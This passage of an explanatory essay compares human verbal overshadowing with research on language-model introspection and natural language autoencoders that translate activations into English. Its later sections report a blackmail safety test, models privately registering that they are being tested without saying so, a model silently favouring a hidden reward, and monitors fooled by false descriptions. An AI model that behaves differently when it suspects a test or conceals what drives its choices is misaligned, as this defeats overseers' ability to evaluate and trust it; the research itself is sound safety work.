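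However, the wine result disappeared in a second round with different wines, and another study contradicts it. *Practising describing wines could help you become a connoisseur* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tested 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers without expert training. Describing a wine helped both groups recognise it four minutes later. Jarrett wonders whether the comparison group did worse because they had done a crossword. But Melcher and Schooler's comparison group also did a crossword, and if that impaired recognition, it would have made describing look less harmful than it was in their experiment.

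The experts may also have been protected by something other than their vocabulary. Their better memory for wine doesn't seem to depend on language, as *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* also concludes. Perhaps they still rely on their sense of smell, regardless of what they have just written.

### What the description interferes with

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first proposed that people confuse the robber's face with their own description of it. On this account, a witness who wrote "thin lips" when the robber's lips were average will look for a thin-lipped man. As support, Chin and Schooler cite an experiment in which describing a face harmed recognition most when participants had to fill 25 lines, guessing if necessary. Guessing presumably led them to write down more false details.

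Many studies have found no relation between how well people describe a face and how often they recognise it, although there should be one if false details in the descriptions fully explained the impairment. *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) adds that describing one face can make people worse at recognising another face they saw but never described. Chin and Schooler report an experiment with 13 faces in which describing only the last one impaired recognition of the other 12. In another experiment, describing a car made people worse at recognising a face, and false details about a car are unlikely to have corrupted their memory of the face.

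These results suggest that describing something changes how people look at what they see next. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but they have to describe it one feature at a time, and they may still be inspecting features when they reach the line-up. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without any description. After watching the robbery video, their participants looked at large letters made of small ones. Those who had to name the small letters then identified the robber less often than a control group, and those who named the large letters did so more often. This explanation also fits evidence that waiting, listening to music or doing a maze after the description can undo the harm.

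Or describing might make people more cautious. A witness who has just struggled for five minutes to describe a man may doubt that she remembers him well enough to accuse anyone. In the 2014 replication, describers who failed to pick the robber were more likely than the control group to say that he wasn't there, and less likely to pick the wrong man. When the description came just before the line-up, wrong picks made up about 15 percentage points less of the describers' errors. An invented control group of 100 shows what this means:

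| | Pick the robber | Pick someone else | Say he is not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Describers, after applying the average differences | 34 | 30 | 36 |

In this example, 16 fewer people pick the robber and 16 more say "not there", while the number of wrong picks stays the same. Wrong picks should have fallen if describing the robber only made people more cautious, and risen if it only made them worse at telling him from the other men. Perhaps it did both, and the two effects on wrong picks cancelled out.

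The replication cannot settle this because the robber was in every line-up. In 2004 Clare and Lewandowsky used some line-ups without him, and on these the participants who had described him did better than the control group because they more often said correctly that he was absent. When participants had to choose somebody, describing him made no difference. Greater caution would produce both results. But Chin and Schooler cite other experiments that found overshadowing even when people had to choose. They also cite work by Brown and Lloyd-Jones that measured caution separately and found that people had become worse at telling faces they had seen before from new ones. Chin and Schooler expect to find different causes in different situations. *When do words hurt?* likewise favours an explanation involving several processes, and notes that changing the final memory test can weaken or even reverse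 the effect.

Mental imagery may also play a part. Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, found verbal overshadowing in 70 control participants but not in 61 people who cannot form mental images. Perhaps control participants who described what they had seen were consulting a mental image of it, and their words interfered with that image. Alternatively, people without imagery may already remember things feature by feature, so a shift towards features would not harm their memory.

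Whatever the mechanism, the original memory seems to survive. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino discuss another of the 1990 experiments, in which describing what they had seen did participants less harm when they had only a short time to respond. Presumably they answered from the visual memory before the verbal one could interfere. According to *At a loss from words*, the name "overshadowing" was meant to convey that words hide the perceptual memory without erasing it.

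So when someone describes a robber and then fails to pick him out of a line-up, this doesn't show that she described him wrongly, let alone that describing him changed her experience of seeing him. In the robbery and wine experiments, people wrote their descriptions after they had finished watching or tasting, so writing couldn't have changed what watching or tasting had been like. It could at most have changed later experiences, for example by making the witness see the faces in the line-up as separate features.

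## What language models can report about their own internal states

Researchers can measure a language model's internal state, change it, and check whether what the model writes about itself changes too. This is close to playing back what a witness experienced during a robbery and comparing it with her description, which nobody can do.

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and at every layer the model encodes the token and relevant context as a long list of numbers called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for each token that could come next, picks a token and repeats. Activations can encode things that appear nowhere in the text, such as an intermediate result in a sum.

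Simply asking a model about its internal states proves little. Models learn from human writing, including diaries, novels and interviews in which people describe their thoughts and feelings. A model can therefore convincingly describe an inner life by continuing the text as a person would, whatever its activations encode. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings with widely shared theories about why people choose things, and a model's training text is full of such theories.

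### Did the state cause the report?

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed that a model's statement about itself counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that caused the statement. They applied this test to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

In one example, they asked a model for a short poem about elephants and a description of the creative process behind it. The model wrote six lines and then listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. A charitable reader could match some of the other steps to something in the model, since the rhyme in the first two lines influenced the rhymes that followed. But Comșa and Shanahan think it far more likely that the model was imitating how human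 writers describe their work, so the description fails the test.

The other example is about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The user sets it, and the model does not receive it as part of its input. When Comșa and Shanahan told Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes and "quivering scents" and answered "high". It wasn't always right, but when it was, the temperature had influenced the answer through the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection.

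This standard is generous, because anyone who read the two sentences could have guessed the temperature just as well. It seems better to reserve the term "introspective report" for statements that a model does not infer from its own text, a definition that also excludes the temperature example.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, designed an experiment to meet this stricter standard. It has four steps:

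1. *Make a vector for a concept.* Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activation just before the answer begins. Subtracting the average activation for many other words leaves a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for what is specific to bread.
2. *Insert it.* Lindsey adds this vector to the model's activations at one layer while the model reads a new prompt and answers it.
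3. *Ask about it.* The new prompt explains that an experimenter may inject "thoughts" into the model, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. *Judge the answer.* Another model checks that the answer is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim *before* mentioning the concept.

In symbols, let *a*(*w*) be the activation for the word *w*, *ā* the average for other words, *h* an activation during the new prompt and *s* the strength of the injection. Then

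*v*(*w*) = *a*(*w*) − *ā*

*h*′ = *h* + *s* × *v*(*w*)

where *h*′ is the altered activation.

Lindsey tested several of Anthropic's Claude models on 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the layers and at a suitable strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but had some success with every category of concept Lindsey tried.

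It matters whether a model claims to detect an injected concept before or after mentioning it, because the injection tends to make the model write about the concept anyway. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" where it didn't belong, and then corrected itself. It could have worked out the answer by reading its own words, so such trials don't count as successes.

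Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. This suggests that the injection doesn't just make the model say yes. In another test, the prompt let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it didn't have to claim a detection in order to write the injected word. It still detected 18% of the injections.

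Most attempts fail, however. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. When injections are too strong, the model becomes incoherent or can write only about the injected concept. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Even successful answers contain details that nobody can check, such as the claim that a thought feels like a gentle intrusion, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made them up.

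In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the bread vector while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often answered that it had meant the word, and invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced answer did not have this effect. The text was identical in every case, so the model's answer about its intention depended partly on its earlier activations.

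### Four criteria

Lindsey requires an introspective description to meet four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* The description is true.
- *Grounding.* The state causes the description, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
- *Internality.* The influence of the state doesn't pass through text the model has already written. This excludes the temperature example.
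- *Metacognitive representation.* The model internally registers that it is in the state, and its description comes from that, not directly from the state.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with an example in which an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it in a way that makes it likely to write "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then the stimulation makes it write "love". The sentence is true, the stimulation caused it, and the model did not infer it from earlier text. But the model need not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love until it finished the sentence, because it turned the state directly into a word.

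This resembles the difference between expressing a belief and reporting it. "I am thinking about love" has the grammar of a report, but here it conveys no more than the word "love" alone would. Rosenthal holds that a real report expresses a higher-order thought, and Lindsey notes that some people use that term for a metacognitive representation.

The detection question is meant to avoid this problem. Injecting a vector for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread", but has no obvious tendency to make the model write "yes". To write "yes" only when a vector has been injected, the model must process some information about its own state, if only that the state doesn't fit the text. Lindsey concedes that this is indirect evidence and that the experiments don't identify the metacognitive representation itself.

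A successful answer therefore has two parts that need separate assessment. Direct translation does not easily explain "Yes, I detect a thought", but it easily explains "It is about bread" once the model has said yes. This is a difficulty for assessing the selectivity thesis, because only the second part specifies the injected content.

### Noticing a change and naming it

Later work supports this division. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They found components, which they call gates, that push the answer towards "No". An injected concept activates many other components that together suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset 200 gates to their values without an injection, the share of injections the model detected fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

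To measure naming separately, they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the gates working normally and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset. The model can thus often name a concept that it would have denied detecting, much like a patient with blindsight. Conversely, *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding by Lederman and Mahowald that a model can detect that something has changed internally without identifying what.

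Training seems to cause some of the failures to report injections. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this also trains them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection of a weaker injection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. But training also makes the answers informative. Before it, the model's answer was yes about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. In another model, for which developers had published versions from several stages of training, reliable answers first appeared during training on pairs of better and worse responses.

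Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked where a change had occurred, not what it was about. The model sees ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model has to answer with a label or "none". Only its first token counts, so it cannot use its own text as a clue and the experiment needs no judge. These are the averages over six ways of labelling the tokens:

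| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The results somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. With one labelling, Llama also reported an injection in 87% of the trials without one.

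Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model names a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position it names. Zou and colleagues took the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

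Critics doubt that any of this should be called "introspection". According to Zou and colleagues, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the models may just be detecting anomalies of some general kind. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an internal change *is* introspective if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation. I think that definition is sufficient for a report such as "something changed at position 6", but such a report conveys very little about the state. Singh and colleagues also discuss models trained to describe activations, including the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026). Some of these models describe their own activations better than other models can. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, since a model already computes in the format of its own activations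 and another model would have to translate them first.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no introspection in eight models with up to 15 billion parameters. The study altered the models' activations while they worked on questions from standard tests, for example by setting some values to zero, rescaling them or adding noise. Ferrara then asked the models whether anything about their computation had changed and, for comparison, asked the same question after sham runs with no alterations.

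One can score the answers by the fraction of pairs in which a real alteration gets a stronger "yes" than a sham one. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007. With so many pairs, Ferrara could conclude that any effect was at most 0.15 percentage points above chance.

In the two models that Ferrara examined most closely, however, the activations did contain the information. A simple classifier that read them could tell real alterations from shams 95.8% and 75.0% of the time. One of those models at first gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it stated lower confidence after a real alteration, and this confidence scored 0.647. After Ferrara trained it on 800 examples, it correctly identified all 100 alterations and all 100 shams in a test with new directions. A lack of vocabulary cannot explain the original failure, because every model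 had the words "yes" and "no". As in blindsight, the information was present but not available for report.

Zou and colleagues' models did much better despite being of similar size. One possible reason is that the changes in their study carried a concept, whereas zeroing or rescaling an activation need not add any particular content. But the two studies also used different models and questions, and Zou and colleagues had selected their concepts for success.

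Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied content that a model had learned without ever seeing it stated. They trained Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, has to choose between washing machines that differ in five respects, including noise and price. The researchers give each character hidden weights *p*₁ to *p*₅, and the right choice is the machine with the higher value of

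*U*(*x*) = Σ *pᵢ* × (*xᵢ* − *minᵢ*) / (*maxᵢ* − *minᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is the machine's noise, price and so on, and *minᵢ* and *maxᵢ* are the ends of the range for that attribute. The training data contain only the choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model to state the weights as numbers.

Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices already correlated 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the weights it stated correlated only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to state weights. To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the model. With either add-on in a pair, the model chose well for the same new character, but it stated the weights accurately with only one of them. The researchers then estimated how much each part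 of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two sets of contributions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the add-ons that produced accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, where 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the parts in the same proportions.

In the accurate add-ons, reporting and choosing both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. Perhaps the inaccurate models stored the preferences in layers too late for the reporting process to use. This would explain why a smaller model reported more accurately when the researchers confined its training to the early layers.

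If so, the early model was like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. A preference guided its choices, and it had all the words it needed to describe that preference, but its description came from a source other than the preference itself. Strictly speaking, though, the researchers asked about Gregor Samsa's preferences, not the model's state. An accurate answer may only express what the model has learned about Gregor, just as "It's raining" expresses a belief about the weather.

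### Content without a name

Lindsey, Macar and colleagues, and Zou and colleagues all built their concept vectors from English words. Their experiments can therefore show that a model sometimes reports content that has a name. They also show that a name is not enough, since the models missed most of the named concepts or did much worse with some than with others. But a vector made from a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" cannot test the reporting reading of the selectivity thesis, which is about content that fits no shared concept.

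The same researchers also injected some directions that have no name, mostly as controls. Lindsey tried 100 random vectors, and the model claimed to detect 9, though only when they were much larger than the concept vectors needed to be. Reversed concept vectors, which point away from a concept such as bread, worked about as well as ordinary ones at a suitable strength. In both cases the model named concepts such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern, and Lindsey suspects confabulation. Macar and colleagues subtracted one easily detected concept from another and injected the difference. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected the injection whichever concept was subtracted from the other. In Zou and colleagues' task, by contrast, models located random vectors less often than chance.

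A model can sometimes report *that* an unnamed direction is present, but nobody has shown that it can report *what* the direction represents. The reporting reading predicts this, but we would also expect it if the direction represented nothing. A random vector may be more like static on a screen than an unnamed shade of green, in which case there is no correct answer to compare with the model's answer of "mirror".

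Concept vectors also differ in how strongly each one, by itself, favours the word for its concept. Macar and colleagues found that this correlated fairly strongly (0.605) with how far the vector lay along the line from the average missed concept to the average detected one. But they also tested whether alignment with the model's output words explains detection, and concluded that it doesn't.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they computed the direction that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. They then split concept vectors of the kind Lindsey used into two parts, a combination of at most 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of each vector's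 variance.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced either the word part or the remainder of the vector with the same part of another sport's vector, scaling both kinds of replacement to the same size. Replacing the word part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also prevented the word part from changing as a result.

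Some of this follows from the method, since the researchers found the word directions by looking for effects on words. More surprisingly, reasoning also depends on these directions. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must first work out that the animal is a spider. In 90 questions of this kind, exchanging the word part of the unspoken step changed the answer accordingly 61% of the time. Exchanging the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the word part was held fixed. Other processing doesn't need the word directions. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these directions, the model called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

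This looks like an example of the selectivity thesis in a machine, including the version about access consciousness. Information outside the word directions guides what the model writes, but the model can't easily report it or reason with it. Yet some of this information, such as the language of the passage, has an ordinary name. Gurnee and colleagues have shown that content must be in a certain *format* before a model can report it, not that it must fit a shared concept. The format can also change on request. A model that is breaking text into lines tracks their length without activating any number words, but it activates them when asked how long a line is.

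None of this settles whether models are conscious. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between Claude and the workspace they attribute to the human brain. But even a perfect match would be evidence of access consciousness, and theories disagree about whether experience comes with that.

Gurnee and colleagues' method finds only concepts that have a single token as their name, so it can miss the concepts on which the selectivity thesis needs evidence. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept that no English phrase fits might not show up at all. In a better test, modelled on the paint chips, researchers would look for a direction that demonstrably guides a model's behaviour but that neither they nor the model can name. They would then inject either that direction twice or that direction followed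 by a close neighbour, and ask the model whether the two injections were the same. If the model answered correctly, it would have the sort of information that Anna has when she can tell two greens apart but can't say which is which.

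## How much of a language model's internal state can be put into English

Asking a model about itself can reveal only what the model puts in its answer. Researchers can get around this by training another model to read the activations and describe them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a way to score such descriptions without knowing in advance what the activations encode. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must have carried.

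They call the pair a natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from that code, which in this case is written in English.

### From an activation to English and back

The method has four steps:

1. *Record an activation.* The target model reads some text, and the researchers save its activation for one token, at a layer about two thirds of the way through. They scale all activations to the same length, so only the direction counts.
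2. *Describe it.* A copy of the target model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks what an activation represents. The activation itself sits in the prompt where a word would normally be. The verbaliser answers in a few short paragraphs.
3. *Rebuild it.* Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers as long as the activation.
4. *Train both on the error.* Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its numbers closer to the original, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a small error.

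Plain copies of the model cannot do this, because they have never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by showing Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asking what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude's answers are guesses, since it sees only the text. The researchers then train the verbaliser to produce these answers from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the answers.

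The score is the *fraction of variance explained*. If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt version and *h̄* the average of all activations, then

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that ignores the descriptions and always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and reconstructing from the descriptions gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial exercise and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

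In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line is about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, and the model then ends the next line with "rabbit". The same description also includes a quoted phrase about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the text.

### What the missing part might be

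In one sense English can express all of a language model's internal state, because anybody can read out the numbers in an activation, as Anna read out the settings of her lamp. So a score of 0.7 does not mean that 30% of the state is ineffable. Reading out the numbers would satisfy Searle's principle that anything one can mean can be said, but nobody would understand the result. The interesting question is how much a description can convey in concepts that its reader has.

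Incomplete training probably accounts for some of the missing part. The score of the autoencoder for Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training. The same English words were available throughout, so a lack of words cannot have kept the earlier score down. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before.

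The score also depends on the length of the description. It fell substantially when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed descriptions to two or three sentences, and since the full descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, longer ones might raise it. An activation may also contain noise, which is variation that doesn't affect anything the model does and so has no meaning for words to capture. The reconstructor may also make errors even when the description is adequate. Missing words could explain the rest of the shortfall, but nobody has measured how large that part is.

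Unlike Ji and colleagues' *H*(*X*|*Y*), variance doesn't measure how many possibilities a description leaves open. It is also a poor guide to importance. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a small share of a concept vector's variance mostly determined which concept the model named. The missing 30% could therefore include what matters most to the model's behaviour, or nothing that affects it.

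A high score also does not show that the *meaning* of the English carried the information, because the two models might have developed a private code. In some early runs without the initial exercise, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for subtler codes in the finished autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information does not depend on the exact wording.

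The verbaliser could also do well by repeating the text the target model had just read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to work from only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description. It scored 0.64. An autoencoder that described activations from 12 consecutive tokens scored about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text. A large part of a good score may therefore reflect the text the model read rather than how the model processed it.

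### Being tested without mentioning it

Still, the descriptions sometimes mention things that appear in neither the text nor the model's answer. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But a description of one of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

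Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for similar remarks in 16 sets of test transcripts and in ordinary use. They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, had the autoencoder describe each activation, and counted the transcript if even one description treated the situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these rates:

| Setting | Transcripts with a sign of test awareness |
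|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, the model never said that it was being tested. The rate was above 5% in 10 of the 16 sets, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

A transcript counts if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the measure is vulnerable to false alarms. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count. The low rate in ordinary use is good evidence that mistakes are rarer than that, at least in such conversations. The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's own words than in the descriptions, perhaps because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens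 long.

Because nobody can check directly whether a model represents a situation as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect whether it does. Adding a vector for "being tested" to the model's activations raised the rate, and subtracting the vector lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same for each.

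Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that all these changes would have the same effect on a representation of something else, such as an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark. They are right that the results don't establish a belief about being tested, but which of these the model represents hardly matters for the selectivity thesis. "This looks like a test" and "this prompt looks artificial" are both easy to say in English, and in the blackmail test the model sometimes writes the first. A lack of vocabulary therefore doesn't explain why it leaves this out in other tests.

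A model may have left part of its internal state unreported simply because nobody asked about it. A follow-up question would not settle whether this is the reason, since the model could work out the answer afresh by rereading the transcript, or could answer dishonestly. The information may also have failed to reach the part of the processing that produces answers, as in Ferrara's experiment.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave a model two similar puzzles, one of them self-contradictory. The model answered both with "Noor is the youngest", but while it processed the contradictory puzzle, its activations matched the phrase "contradiction between the statements". Gurnee and colleagues' word directions show only fragments of a phrase, such as "black" for "black hole". Gong and colleagues have the model complete these fragments into whole phrases, then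 check how well each phrase fits the activation.

### False descriptions that score well

Autoencoders also confabulate. After Claude Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description had the right topic but included a false claim that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. This kind of error is typical, since about 64% of the verbaliser's claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of those about finer details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but further training did not make false claims less common.

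One would expect so many errors to spoil the reconstruction. An experiment with Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, shows how little they need to. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the initial descriptions false. The two ended up with nearly the same score:

| Initial descriptions | Fraction of variance explained | Plausible statements at the end |
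|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

A statement counted as plausible here if it was true of the text. By that measure, 99.3% of what the second autoencoder wrote was implausible, yet it still rebuilt the activations almost as well as the first. The first autoencoder's share of plausible statements had also fallen during the main training, from 21% to 7.6%.

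The few true statements may provide most of the information the reconstructor uses. Both autoencoders usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and one trained to describe only the last token reached 0.67. False statements could also help if they vary consistently with the text. If a verbaliser always wrote about Portuguese fishing villages when the text was about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor could learn to interpret the villages as textiles.

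Training does remove statements that carry no information. When Claude ended every initial description by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps because it was the same for every activation. These experiments used one small model whose descriptions were much less accurate than those for Claude Opus 4.6, so the figures may not hold for larger models. But the experiments show that the score alone is not evidence that a description is true.

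Šekrst and Geld explain why a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being entirely true. The reconstructor only has to identify the activation, just as "the tall man by the window who hates parties" will help you find him even if he loves parties. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be all the reconstructor needs, so the score might not change even if the second half is false.

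*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5. The test measured which of two descriptions the reconstructor turned into something closer to the real activation. When the alternative described a different conversation, the right description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with chance for a sample of 35 conversations.

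In one of these pairs, the false version replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Changes like this increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A false description in nearly the same words therefore gave a more accurate reconstruction than a true one in different words. Even so, paraphrasing added little error relative to the differences that distinguish activations. When an outside model rewrote a description, the error typically rose by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description.

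Denamganaï tested only claims about the conversation's content, such as whether it concerned trademarks. Anyone who has the conversation can check those without an autoencoder. Claims about what a model intends are harder to check, and he leaves open whether the reconstructor would do better or worse with them.

### Does the verbaliser only read the text back?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined older methods, in which one model, the verbaliser, answers questions about another's activations. Typically, the target model reads a country's name and the verbaliser is asked which currency that country uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbaliser answered 64% of the questions correctly, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. For Ministral, the copy given only the text did better than the verbaliser,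 at 68% to 61%.

These tests therefore cannot show that the verbaliser gets anything from the activations except the text. Li and colleagues also found that when a verbaliser contains information that the target model lacks, it tends to use that information in its answers. They did not test natural language autoencoders, but the verbaliser in one is also a full language model and could fill gaps in the same way.

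Some results are hard to explain as repetition. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used an old puzzle from research on word meanings, in which subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give a result close to "queen". The researchers built more than 30,000 such combinations and had the verbalisers of four models describe them. At the best position, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word.

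Each activation came from a prompt about a single word, so no text contained the answer. A verbaliser might still have detected "king" and "woman" in the mixture and produced "queen" by association. But the descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the target even more often. The wording of a description therefore seems to depend on the activation, even when no text produced that activation.

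Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions capture something that affects the model's behaviour. In the description of the rabbit couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to the model's real activation at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some endings were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

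This may only have made the model more likely to write "mouse", since the researchers had inserted that word. Another experiment avoids the problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of the relevant activation and again added the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so.

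Small changes to the prompt could remove the behaviour in this experiment. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out a state that influences the choice, but they deny that this shows what the state is, because a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions and a tendency towards certain outputs would all respond to the edit in the same way. This seems right, but the descriptions still have more in their favour than the reconstruction score, because an experimenter can use them to make predictions about how a model will change, and those predictions can fail.

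### Information the model could not report from the text

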